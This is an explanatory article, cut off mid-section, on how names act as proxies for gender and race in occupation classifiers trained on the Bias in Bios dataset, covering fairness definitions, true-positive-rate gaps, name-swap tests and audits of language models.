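# Removing names as a cue in occupation classifiers

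## Predicting an occupation from a biography, and what a name reveals

An occupation classifier is a program that takes a text about a person, such as an online biography, and assigns that person one occupation from a fixed list. Recruiters and job platforms find such programs useful because people describe much of their working lives in free text rather than in forms with a field for job title. The text usually includes the person's name, which suggests their likely gender, ethnicity, age and class. A classifier trained on past examples can learn these associations and treat Nancy differently from Neil even when their biographies are otherwise identical. Researchers have tried to prevent this by deleting names, swapping them, penalising a classifier during training when its results vary with names, or erasing gender from the numbers it computes internally. These methods serve different ideas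 of fairness, but they all face the problem that other words in a biography often carry the same information as the name.

### From text to probabilities

An occupation classifier gives each occupation a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used about the simplest kind. It has a numerical weight for each combination of word and occupation. To score "nurse" for a biography, it adds the nurse weights of all the words present, plus a constant. It scores every other occupation the same way, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A higher score for nurse therefore increases its probability and lowers all the others. The classifier predicts the occupation with the highest probability.

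To set the weights during training, the program works through thousands of texts whose occupations the researchers already know. For each text it computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the true occupation. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss. The loss does not depend on why a word helps. If "Nancy" appears more often in the biographies of nurses than in those of surgeons, a positive weight from "Nancy" to nurse lowers the loss, just as a positive weight from "patient" does.

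More elaborate classifiers differ in how they turn the text into numbers, and the most recent ones need no training on biographies. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, gave four open large language models a biography with a question about the person's job, and converted the models' scores for the occupation words into probabilities with the same softmax function. Such models have still learned from text in which names and jobs occur together, but they did so earlier and on a far larger scale.

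De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) explained in *Bias in Bios* why recruiters would want an occupation classifier. Automated systems already use people's online profiles to advertise vacancies and find candidates, and both tasks require knowing a person's current occupation. Some professional networking sites ask for this in a structured field. Elsewhere, recruiters browse candidates' own websites and work it out by hand, which a classifier could do for them. A mistake can harm the person misclassified, since a surgeon labelled as a nurse may never appear in a search for surgeons.

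### The Bias in Bios dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues built for their study. They searched sixteen snapshots, taken from 2014 to 2018, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that begin with something resembling a name (two capitalised words), followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's standard list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some variants, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. Removing duplicates left 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 biographies (30 per cent) for professors and 1,406 for rappers. The team used 65 per cent of the biographies for training, 10 per cent for validation and 25 per cent (99,335) for testing.

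De-Arteaga and colleagues found each biography by its first sentence, which states the person's occupation. They used that occupation as the label, removed the sentence, and had a classifier predict the label from the remaining text. In their invented example, the biography opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", then says that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes". The classifier receives only the second part. "Patient support" points towards nursing, and "surgery" might point towards a surgeon. The remaining text also contains the words "She" and "Nancy", which don't describe her work.

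The team also gave each biography a gender label based on its pronouns. English biographies are mostly written in the third person, usually by their subjects or people who know them, so "she" is probably how the subject would describe herself. This is still a guess, since nobody can be sure who wrote a given page. The label is also binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it erases people who are neither men nor women. The dataset has no labels for race, age or class.

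The occupation labels record whichever title a biography's first sentence gives, so a surgeon who also teaches may be labeled a professor. The rule against duplicates treats biographies with the same first name, last name and occupation as one person's unless the middle names differ, which must occasionally have merged two different people. People with online biographies are also not a representative sample of the workforce, as the share of professors shows. These limits matter little when comparing classifiers on the same data, but they make accuracy on Bias in Bios a poor predictor of accuracy on other data, such as a nursing agency's files.

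The dataset is useful for studying bias mainly because its occupations are unevenly split between men and women. Women make up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test portion, and An and colleagues report that they make up 90.9 per cent of the nurses and 24 per cent of the pastors. *TaCo* (2023), a study of how to erase gender from language models' internal representations, reports that someone who knows only a person's occupation in this dataset can guess the person's gender correctly 62 per cent of the time. Because gender and occupation help predict each other here, a program trained to lower its loss will use the connection.

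Researchers have since used the dataset well beyond its original purpose. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses it to find the gender associations of professions in an image generator. The training set in that paper has 257,478 biographies, while the original has 258,370. Copies of the dataset therefore differ slightly, which may explain small differences between published results.

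### How a name turns into numbers

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is another feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In an example from Romanov and colleagues, a mention of coding experience should raise the predicted probability that someone is a software engineer, but there is no good reason for a mention of softball to lower it. If it does, the likely cause is that softball players are more often women and software engineers more often men. Many proxies are also legitimately relevant to predicting an occupation. The word "surgery" is relevant in this way, and would also be a proxy for gender wherever most surgeons are men. A first name is a proxy for several protected attributes but carries almost no information about a person's duties.

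A program that gives each word its own weight treats "Nancy" and "Susan" as unrelated, so what it learns about one name doesn't carry over to the other. Most language software now uses word embeddings instead, which represent each word as a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words from similar contexts end up with similar lists. Dev (2020) explains in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* that embeddings shrink a vocabulary that would otherwise need around 100,000 dimensions to a manageable size, but the individual numbers no longer have a readable meaning. An engineer therefore cannot remove gender by finding the number that stores it and setting it to zero.

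Names have embeddings like any other word. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, tested what those embeddings contain. They took first names from US Social Security records, kept the ones that occurred at least 1,000 times, and removed names such as May and Virginia, whose embeddings mostly reflect a month and a state. They then looked up each name in an embedding that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news, and sorted the names into twelve groups with k-means clustering. This procedure places twelve centres among the lists of numbers, assigns every name to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its names, and repeats until the groups settle. It received no information about anyone's sex, age or race. Swinger and colleagues added the demographic statistics afterwards, and seven of the twelve groups looked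 like this:

| Names typical of the group | Female | Mean year of birth | Largest racial or ethnic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% | 1968 | 84% white |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% | 1993 | 95% white |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | 89% | 1978 | 48% Black, 47% white |
| Kamal, Nailah, Kya | 65% | 1991 | 56% white, 32% Asian |
| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic |
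| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon | 5% | 1984 | 59% white, 32% Black |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred | 4% | 1976 | 86% white |

The groups differ by sex, generation and ethnicity, often in combination. One of the twelve groups consisted largely of Israeli names, a category few American researchers would have thought to define in advance. In the same embedding, the occupation words most closely associated with the Janice group were "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman", while those for the Dashaun group were "cab driver", "jailer" and "schoolboy". A classifier that takes such embeddings as input therefore has occupational stereotypes before it processes any biographies.

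The groups are all racially mixed. Even the one that includes Marquisha and Latisha is less than half Black by these statistics, so an embedding gives only probabilities about a person's race. Swinger and colleagues found no group of first names that corresponded to Asian Americans, however many groups they asked for, and they suggest that Asian American naming practices may be the reason. When they clustered surnames, a largely Asian group appeared immediately (Yu, Tamashiro, Heng, Feng, Nakamura). Romanov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of first and last names for the people in Bias in Bios and also found a mostly Asian cluster.

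Large language models compute a new embedding for a name in each sentence, and these embeddings also contain information about gender. An and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 470 first names over a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences. Separately, they found the direction along which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ most, leaving out the pair "Mary" and "John" so that no first name would influence the result. In all four models, a name's position along this direction correlated strongly with the share of people with that name who are female. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a simple classifier that used only this position guessed a name's usual gender correctly 75 per cent of the time, as often as one that used the entire embedding. A classifier that used a random direction was correct 47 per cent of the time. Accuracy was limited partly because they deliberately included ambiguous names.

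### Name statistics and their errors

To check whether a classifier treats groups differently, researchers need to know who belongs to which group. If no one has asked the people themselves, researchers use statistics on names. For sex, the standard American source is the Social Security Administration's count of baby names. The count leaves out names that occur fewer than five times in a year (FlowingData, *The Most Gender-Switched Names in US History*, 2019). It is also harder to use for names that shifted over the decades from mostly boys to mostly girls, or the reverse.

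Two main kinds of source link names to race. The Census Bureau publishes the racial composition of common surnames, and its 2010 file covers 162,253 surnames and about 90 per cent of the population. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 first names, drawn from about 2.7 million names on mortgage applications where applicants reported their own race. The list works well for white applicants, most of whom have first names whose bearers are more than 85 per cent white. It works badly for Black applicants because most of them have first names whose bearers are less than 20 per cent Black.

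Mortgage applicants are not typical Americans either. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names*, built a much larger list of 136,000 first names from the voter files of six Southern states, so it has a regional slant instead. They noted that nobody could check either list against the whole country, because the census then offered no first names by race. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (April 2026) contains the first census data on first names since 1990, broken down by sex and by race, which were not available to the 2019 studies of occupation classifiers.

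All these tables lead to errors in the same way, which *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) illustrates with the name Leslie. If 77 per cent of the Leslies in a reference table are women, a program that picks the more likely gender will label every Leslie a woman and get 23 per cent of them wrong. More data will not help, because the name alone does not show which Leslies are men.

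Alex is a harder case, because birth records make the name look clearly male. According to Name Census, a website that presents the Social Security counts, 96.7 per cent of registered Alexes are male. Romanov and colleagues report that 98 per cent of the names in those records lean at least 70 to 30 one way or the other, and Alex would count among them. Yet Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, cite Alex as a name with no unique gender association in the United States and Canada. Both can be true, because a birth register lists an Alexandra as Alexandra, whereas a biography gives whatever name she goes by. Romanov and colleagues point out that a system that guesses gender from names while in use will probably classify a woman called Alex as a man, and will then fail to correct any bias against her as a woman.

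Error rates also differ between groups. Lockhart and colleagues asked 19,924 authors of social science articles for their gender and race and compared the answers with the guesses of common software. The most popular gender tool was wrong for 4.6 per cent of people overall, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43 per cent of Chinese women and every non-binary person, since it has no non-binary category. Chinese names are difficult partly because different names can have the same spelling in Roman letters. "Zhang Wei", for example, can be either a masculine or a feminine name. The best race tool mislabelled fewer than 10 per cent of white, Chinese and Korean authors, but more than half of the Black, Filipino and Middle Eastern or North African ones.

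These errors don't affect the gender results on Bias in Bios, since the gender labels there come from pronouns. They can affect the race results, because Romanov and colleagues had to infer race, which they reduced to white and non-white, from first names and surnames. They classified each name using a cut-off of one half, averaged the two classifications, and drew the label at random with that probability. Taken literally, this means that a person whose first name is classified as white but whose surname is not has an equal chance of getting either label.

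A racial gap measured with such labels is a gap between people with different kinds of names. If many Black people end up in the white group, it probably understates the gap between Black and white people. The labels are still reasonable for studying how others perceive a person, which is the use Lockhart and colleagues argue for, and a classifier that responds to names is responding to something like that perception.

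### Group, individual and token

A name does more than signal group membership. Gautam and colleagues, drawing on anthropology, point out that names both place a person in a category and single that person out from everybody else, and that these two functions sometimes conflict. To a program, a name is also a string of characters, which may be common or rare and may be stored whole or in pieces. An and colleagues mention that, besides demographics, language models treat names differently because of their frequency, the number of pieces they are split into and their association with famous people. Whether it is objectionable to use a name to predict an occupation depends on which of these aspects of the name affects the prediction.

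A name can change the predicted occupation by signalling a group, such as gender. Suppose that the rest of a biography fits a nurse and a surgeon equally well, and that the name settles the person's gender. In Bias in Bios, women are 90.9 per cent of the nurses and 14.6 per cent of the surgeons. The probability of "nurse" is therefore 0.909 / (0.909 + 0.146), or 86 per cent, for a woman and 0.091 / (0.091 + 0.854), or 10 per cent, for a man, so the same description of their work leads to opposite predictions.

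Because the data are unevenly split, a program that takes gender into account will be right more often than one that ignores it, as long as the rest of the text leaves the occupation open. That might justify using gender to estimate how many nurses and surgeons appear in a large collection of web pages, but it doesn't justify using it in recruiting. The extra correct predictions go to people who match the pattern of their occupation, while the extra mistakes go to female surgeons and male nurses, who did nothing to cause them and cannot correct them by writing a better biography. Names also carry associations that are harder to measure than gender. Gautam and colleagues mention that Germans associate the name Kevin with lower social class, and a classifier trained on German biographies could reproduce that prejudice when predicting someone's job.

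Recognising an individual by name is different from generalising about a group. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran their neural network on part of Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography and showed how much weight it gave each word. It gave "software" and "architect" very large weights and predicted "software engineer", so the job words seem to have been enough in this instance. A large language model would hardly need them, because the name Bill Gates appears in so many of its training texts about computers. If it answers from that knowledge, it relies on facts about this particular man rather than a generalisation about men, and it is hard to see that as discrimination.

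A model that recognizes a person by name has also not inferred the occupation from the biography, so a test that includes well-known people will overstate how well the model classifies strangers. It may assign the wrong occupation to a schoolteacher named Bill Gates. Recognition also helps only people who are already written about on the web. If most of those people in a given occupation are men, predictions will be more accurate for men in that occupation, even without any stereotype. Even older classifiers were not entirely free of this problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues used word embeddings trained on another part of the web archive that supplied the biographies. But the embedding of a first name combines information about everyone who has it, so a common name like Nancy could reveal little about any one person.

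The third possibility is the least defensible, although it involves no prejudice in the ordinary sense. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common English name tends to be a single token with a well-trained embedding, while a rare one may be split into several fragments that appeared mostly in unrelated words during training. Names that are also ordinary words have a similar problem, which is why Swinger and colleagues removed May and Virginia. If a prediction changes for such a reason, the change is noise. It reflects neither the person's work nor anything true about the person's group, so keeping it brings no gain in accuracy. The noise also doesn't affect everyone equally, because a name that is rare in English text is often common in Vietnamese or Yoruba.

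The effects of a name's demographic associations, frequency and tokenization are hard to separate in an experiment. Replacing "Nancy" with "Duc" in a biography changes the apparent gender, but it also changes the apparent ethnicity, the frequency of the name and possibly the number of tokens, any of which could change the prediction. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only reasonably common names, as An and colleagues and Swinger and colleagues did, and by averaging over many names of each kind. However, the results are then least informative about people with rare names, for whom the software is likely to work worst.

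## What it could mean for a name not to matter

The claim that a name should not matter to an occupation classifier can mean any of four things. Under blindness, the classifier never receives the name. Under name-swap invariance, its prediction stays the same when one name is swapped for another. Under equal opportunity, it recognises the same share of female surgeons as of male surgeons. Under demographic parity, it labels the same share of women as of men as surgeons, whatever jobs they hold. A method for removing the influence of names can meet one of these standards without bringing the classifier any closer to another.

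### Four definitions

Let x be a biography without the name, n the name, and f(x, n) the probabilities that a classifier computes for the occupations. The classifier is blind to the name if it computes them from x alone, so that

f(x, n) = h(x)

for some function h. The same definition works for a protected attribute such as gender. A classifier can be blind to a gender label and still read the name.

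Name-swap invariance is a condition on the output instead of the input. It requires

f(x, n) = f(x, n′)

for every biography x and every pair of names n and n′. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied the same idea for words that refer to social groups. They worked on programs that detect toxic comments, one of which rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2 per cent. Their definition lets the two outputs differ by up to a chosen tolerance, ε.

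Equal opportunity and demographic parity compare groups of people. Write Y for a person's true occupation, Ŷ for the predicted one and G for the person's group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates (TPRs), which means that for every occupation c

P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, G = woman) = P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, G = man).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of women in occupation c whom the classifier assigns to c. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined the condition for decisions with one desirable outcome, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. No single occupation is the desirable outcome here, so researchers apply the condition to each occupation and treat correct classification as the benefit.

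Demographic parity leaves out the true occupation:

P(Ŷ = c | G = woman) = P(Ŷ = c | G = man).

The classifier must assign equal shares of women and men to each occupation, whatever they really do.

An engineer can check name-swap invariance one biography at a time, without knowing anyone's gender. Equal opportunity and demographic parity are properties of whole groups, so measuring them requires a group label for each person. A name swap also changes only the text, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that editing a biography cannot show what a classifier would have predicted if the person described had been of the other gender, because everything else that goes with gender would have to change too. If Nancy had been a man, she might have had a different career and a different biography.

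### Which objective implies which

Blindness guarantees name-swap invariance, because a classifier that never receives the name cannot react to a change in it. Conversely, a classifier that gives the same output for every possible name behaves exactly like a blind one, even if it receives the name. But nobody can test every name, and a classifier may be invariant only for the names used in its training. Garg and colleagues therefore trained with 35 identity terms and kept 12 more for testing.

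Neither property guarantees equal true positive rates. In an invented pool of 40 women and 40 men, 10 of the women and 20 of the men are surgeons, and everyone else is a physician. A classifier that never receives names gives each biography a score for "surgeon". The score is high if the text is about operations and lower if it is mostly about children's health, which more of the women mention. Four of the female surgeons score 0.8, four score 0.4 and two score 0.2. Sixteen of the male surgeons score 0.8 and four score 0.4. Every physician scores 0.1. If the classifier labels everyone above 0.5 a surgeon, it recognises 40 per cent of the female surgeons and 80 per cent of the male ones. Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness" because other features can stand in for the one that the engineer removed.

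An operator could make the two rates equal by using gender openly. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust any existing classifier by giving each group its own cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3 for women and 0.5 for men, the women's TPR rises to 80 per cent. However, the classifier then labels a person whose biography scores 0.4 a surgeon if her name is Nancy and a physician if his name is Neil. Separate cutoffs violate both blindness and name-swap invariance, and may conflict with laws against treating people differently by gender.

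The table compares these two rules with three others for the same 80 people. Percentages for women come first.

| Who receives the label "surgeon" | Blind | Name-swap invariant | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No (40%, 80%) | No (10%, 40%) |
| Women above 0.3, men above 0.5 | No | No | Yes (80%, 80%) | No (20%, 40%) |
| All the surgeons and nobody else, judged by their work alone | Yes | Yes | Yes (100%, 100%) | No (25%, 50%) |
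| 16 male surgeons and 16 female physicians | No | No | No (0%, 80%) | Yes (40%, 40%) |
| Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes (0%, 0%) | Yes (0%, 0%) |

Demographic parity rules out a classifier that is right about everybody, yet it allows one that correctly identifies only male surgeons and makes up the numbers by labelling female physicians as surgeons. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections, and they add that the second result can occur without any ill will when the training data contain few examples from one group. As the last row shows, a program that labels everyone in Bias in Bios a professor satisfies all four objectives but is right 30 per cent of the time, so none of them is much use without a measure of accuracy.

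Even a classifier that labels every biography in the data correctly can fail name-swap invariance. Garg and colleagues describe a case where two identity terms never appear in the same kinds of text. If every Nancy in the data is a nurse and every Neil is a surgeon, a classifier that uses only the names makes no mistakes and has no TPR gap, but swapping the names reverses all its predictions.

### Measuring gaps in true positive rates

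Demographic parity requires more errors as the groups' true occupations diverge. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved this for classifiers with two possible outputs. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which here are the true shares of surgeons in each group. Each mistake changes the number of people labelled surgeons by one, so within a group the labelled share cannot differ from the true share by more than the error rate. If the labelled shares are equal, the two error rates together must therefore be at least as large as the gap between the true shares.

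In a pool of 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons with the same gender shares as in Bias in Bios, 909 of the nurses and 146 of the surgeons would be women. Surgeons would then make up 13.8 per cent of the 1,055 women and 90.4 per cent of the 945 men. Demographic parity would require the classifier to label the same share of women and men as surgeons. Its error rates for the two groups would therefore add up to at least about 77 percentage points, so it would mislabel at least 38 per cent of one group. Such a classifier would be useless to a recruiter and unhelpful to the people it mislabels.

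Equal opportunity has no such built-in cost, since a perfect classifier has a TPR of 100 per cent in every group. De-Arteaga and colleagues had another reason for measuring TPRs, which is that unequal TPRs can make an existing imbalance in an occupation worse. They define the TPR gap for group g in occupation c as

Gap(g, c) = TPR(g, c) − TPR(g′, c),

where g′ is the other group. A negative gap for women means that the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men.

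With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and Romanov and colleagues combine them into a single number, the root mean square (RMS) gap:

RMS gap = √[ (1/|C|) × Σ Gap(g, c)² ].

Here |C| is the number of occupations and the sum runs over all of them. Squaring removes the signs, so a gap against female surgeons cannot cancel a gap against male nurses. It also gives large gaps more weight, which is why Romanov and colleagues preferred it to an average. If two occupations each have a gap of 15 points, the RMS gap is 15. If one has a gap of 30 and the other has none, the average is still 15 but the RMS gap is about 21. Every occupation counts equally, so the gap for rappers affects the result as much as the gap for professors, a much larger group.

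Romanov and colleagues measured these gaps for an ordinary classifier that received names and pronouns, and found an RMS gap of 17.3 points for gender and 5.1 for race. The largest gap for any single occupation was 51.1 points for gender and 12.1 for race. Their training penalty, CoCL, compares names only among people with the same true occupation, which makes it a softened form of equal opportunity.

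### How a gap compounds an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one of their classifiers only on which words appear in each biography. It recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons. Suppose a recruiter runs it on 1,000 surgeons, of whom 146 are women, the same proportion as in the test data. It finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the 854 men. Women make up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons but only 11.6 per cent of those it finds.

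De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this always happens. If a group makes up less than half of an occupation and has the lower TPR, then its share of the correctly recognised members is smaller than its share of the occupation:

if P(G = g | Y = c) < 0.5 and Gap(g, c) < 0, then P(G = g | Y = Ŷ = c) < P(G = g | Y = c).

There are 146 / 854 = 0.171 female surgeons for each male surgeon. The proof multiplies this by the ratio of the female TPR to the male TPR, 0.545 / 0.71 = 0.768, which gives a ratio of 0.131 among those recognised. Because the female TPR is lower, the multiplier is below one and the ratio must fall. The same arithmetic applies to a majority group, but a lower TPR for that group reduces the imbalance instead of compounding it.

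The theorem doesn't establish whether minorities within an occupation have lower TPRs, but in Bias in Bios they generally do. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the TPR gap for women was 0.85 for this classifier, 0.86 for one that averaged word embeddings and 0.82 for a neural network. Men likewise tend to have lower TPRs in occupations where most people are women. The candidates found by a classifier with this pattern are more segregated by gender than the people it searches.

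De-Arteaga and colleagues then simulated ten rounds of repeated use, with the true positives of each round forming the pool for the next. They fitted a straight line to the relation between a group's share of an occupation and its TPR gap in the neural network, so the gap widened as the group shrank. The smaller group's share kept falling. The results were ranges because the same 20-point gap can come from TPRs of 60 and 80 per cent or of 70 and 90 per cent, which lead to different shares. In a simpler calculation, if the TPRs for surgeons stayed at 54.5 per cent for women and 71 per cent for men, women's share would fall from 14.6 per cent to 4.4 per cent after five rounds and 1.2 per cent after ten.

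In the simulation, surgeons drop out of the pool when the classifier misses them, and nobody new joins. This is unrealistic for a whole profession, because real surgeons usually keep their jobs when a search overlooks them, and medical schools train new ones whom no classifier selected. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed. It is most realistic for a chain of automated screenings, in which each program receives only the people the previous one picked.

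### Objections to these measures

Equal opportunity takes people's true occupations as given, although past discrimination may have shaped them. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fairness criteria that perfectly accurate decisions always satisfy from those they may violate, such as demographic parity. If hospitals kept women out of surgery for decades, equal true positive rates for today's surgeons do nothing for the women who became nurses instead. This objection would be strong if the classifier decided who may train as a surgeon. But an occupation classifier only has to identify what people do now, and labelling a nurse a surgeon would not make up for her exclusion from surgery.

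De-Arteaga and colleagues also don't assume that the existing distribution is just. They appeal to a principle from political philosophy that people should avoid compounding an earlier injustice by harming its victims through actions informed by it. If discrimination explains why few surgeons are women, a classifier that overlooks female surgeons more often than male ones compounds that injustice. The principle gives less support to closing gaps in occupations that are imbalanced for innocent reasons, but an employer can seldom tell which occupations these are.

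TPR gaps also leave out false positives, the people whom a classifier assigns to an occupation they do not hold. Hardt and colleagues define a stricter condition, equalised odds, under which predictions may depend on group membership only through the true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal false positive rates as well as equal TPRs. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) therefore notes that equalised odds implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse. With 28 occupations, the TPRs still capture some information about false positives, because wrongly labelling someone a nurse lowers the TPR for their actual occupation.

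TPRs don't show which wrong labels a classifier assigns. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 per cent of female professors as teachers and 10 per cent of male professors as surgeons. The TPR gap for professors is zero, yet the mistakes follow a stereotype and may lead to very different job offers. Equalised odds would rule this out. Researchers can also find this pattern by listing the wrong labels separately for women and men.

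A comparison of two groups can hide larger differences inside them. For example, a classifier could have a TPR of 80 per cent for surgeons who are white women or non-white men, and 40 per cent for those who are non-white women or white men. If the four groups were equally large, the TPR would be 60 per cent for women, men, white people and non-white people alike, so the gender gap and the race gap would both be zero. Romanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial software that guesses gender from photographs made more errors for women with darker skin than for women or darker-skinned people overall. Measuring every combination would solve the problem in principle, but the groups soon become too small for reliable rates. In Bias in Bios, these measurements would also rely on race labels guessed from names, and would still leave out people who are neither men nor women.

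Finally, a TPR gap is not enough to identify its cause. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they depend only on the true outcomes, the predictions and the groups, and they prove that no oblivious measure can distinguish certain situations that most people would judge differently. One classifier may overlook female surgeons because it uses their names, and another with the same gap may do so because it uses their specialties. An experiment that changes only the name can distinguish these cases. Removing names also will not necessarily narrow a gap. Lechner and colleagues prove that the same feature can make a classifier fairer when combined with some features and less fair when combined with others.

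### Gaps in language models

Several studies from 2026 asked language models to classify the biographies directly, but they measured different things. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on 30,000 biographies, with a prompt that listed the 28 occupations. Accuracy ranged from 13.9 per cent to 74.6 per cent, and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored highest. These are small models, with at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not hold for the much stronger commercial models of 2026.

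For each occupation, Kher and colleagues took the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom a model assigned to it. They added up the absolute differences and halved the sum. The result, called the total variation distance, ranged from 13.3 to 28.7 points. It measures demographic parity, so a perfect classifier would not score zero. *TaCo* reports that a person's occupation is enough to guess their gender correctly 62 per cent of the time, which gives a rough idea of what a perfect classifier would score. For two groups of equal size, the best possible guesser's accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the distance, so 62 per cent corresponds to a distance of about 24 points.

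Fifteen of the 16 models had gaps between 20.7 and 28.7 points, close to what the real distribution of jobs would produce, so these gaps are weak evidence of bias in either direction. The model with the smallest gap, SmolLM2-1.7B, classified only 28.7 per cent of the biographies correctly. Someone who chose a model by the gap alone would pick it over Gemma 2 9B, which had a gap of 23.5 points and was right more than twice as often.

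*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out a narrower comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. The auditor selects everyone whose true occupation is in a given sector, then compares how often the model assigns the men and the women to one occupation in that sector. This prevents differences between sectors from affecting the result, but a perfect classifier would still fail the comparison wherever women and men in the same sector hold different jobs.

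In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured TPR gaps instead. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, choose between a person's true occupation and one similar alternative, such as nurse and physician. It was right 83.4 per cent of the time, while the version that Kher and colleagues tested with all 28 options was right 47.1 per cent of the time. The combined gap was 10.3, and it rose to 13.2 after further training on 27,752 real biographies. The main text defines the combined gap as the average of the squared gaps, but an appendix defines it as their root mean square, so its absolute size is uncertain. Comparisons within the study still hold.

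Proskurina and colleagues then trained the model repeatedly on biographies it had written. When it continued the openings of real biographies, the gap reached 20.4 in the fourth round and was 19.4 in the fifth. When it wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while accuracy dropped to 71.7 per cent. These results show that a gap can grow when a system learns from its own output, but need not keep growing. They do not test the simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, because the feedback here passes through training data rather than recruitment.

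The largest reported RMS gap comes from *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), a study of ways to reduce bias in language models. Llama 3.1 correctly classified 76.4 per cent of the women and 69.2 per cent of the men. The study summarises the TPRs as both a simple difference of 6.1 points and an RMS gap of 28.5 points. The simple difference is probably so much smaller because gaps against women in some occupations offset gaps against men in others. The choice of summary can also reverse the conclusion about whether a debiasing method helped. DDP, one of the methods compared, lowered the simple difference to 5.7 points but raised the RMS gap to 30.4.

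An RMS gap of 28.5 points is far above the 17.3 points that Romanov and colleagues found for their classifier, but part of the difference may be chance. The study used a reduced version of the dataset, and random differences in small groups inflate an RMS gap because squaring stops them from cancelling out. Even the full test set has only about 350 rappers, of whom roughly 35 are women, based on the gender shares that Proskurina and colleagues list. Changing one prediction among those 35 moves their TPR by almost 3 points.

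## How much changing only the name changes the prediction

A swap test can show whether a classifier uses names, which a TPR gap alone cannot. Researchers run the classifier on a text, change only the name, run it again, and compare the two outputs. Any difference must come from the name or, in programs that can give different outputs for the same prompt, from random variation.

Researchers may report how many predictions change or the net gap between groups of names, and the two results can look very different. If a program rejects ten candidates only when they are called Neil and ten others only when they are called Nancy, twenty decisions depend on the name but the net gap is zero.

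### Correspondence experiments

The swap test is modelled on the correspondence experiment, in which economists send employers fictitious job applications and vary the names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way. Applications with distinctively White names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts this difference at about 3.2 percentage points.

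Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give a figure of 1.6 points, based on comparing applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. The effect also varied widely between employers.

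A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would get suspicious, so economists spread the names over many applications and compare averages. This shows how employers treat each group, but not whether a particular applicant would have got an interview under another name. A classifier can process the same text under both names, so a swap test can show how the name changes the prediction for each person.

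### Swapping gender indicators in biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues did a similar experiment on the test portion of Bias in Bios, deleting first names and swapping the other explicit gender indicators, so that "she" became "he". The prediction changed for 5.5 per cent of the biographies with the classifier that registers only which words appear, 12.2 per cent with the one that averages word embeddings, and 4.6 per cent (about 4,600 people) with the neural network.

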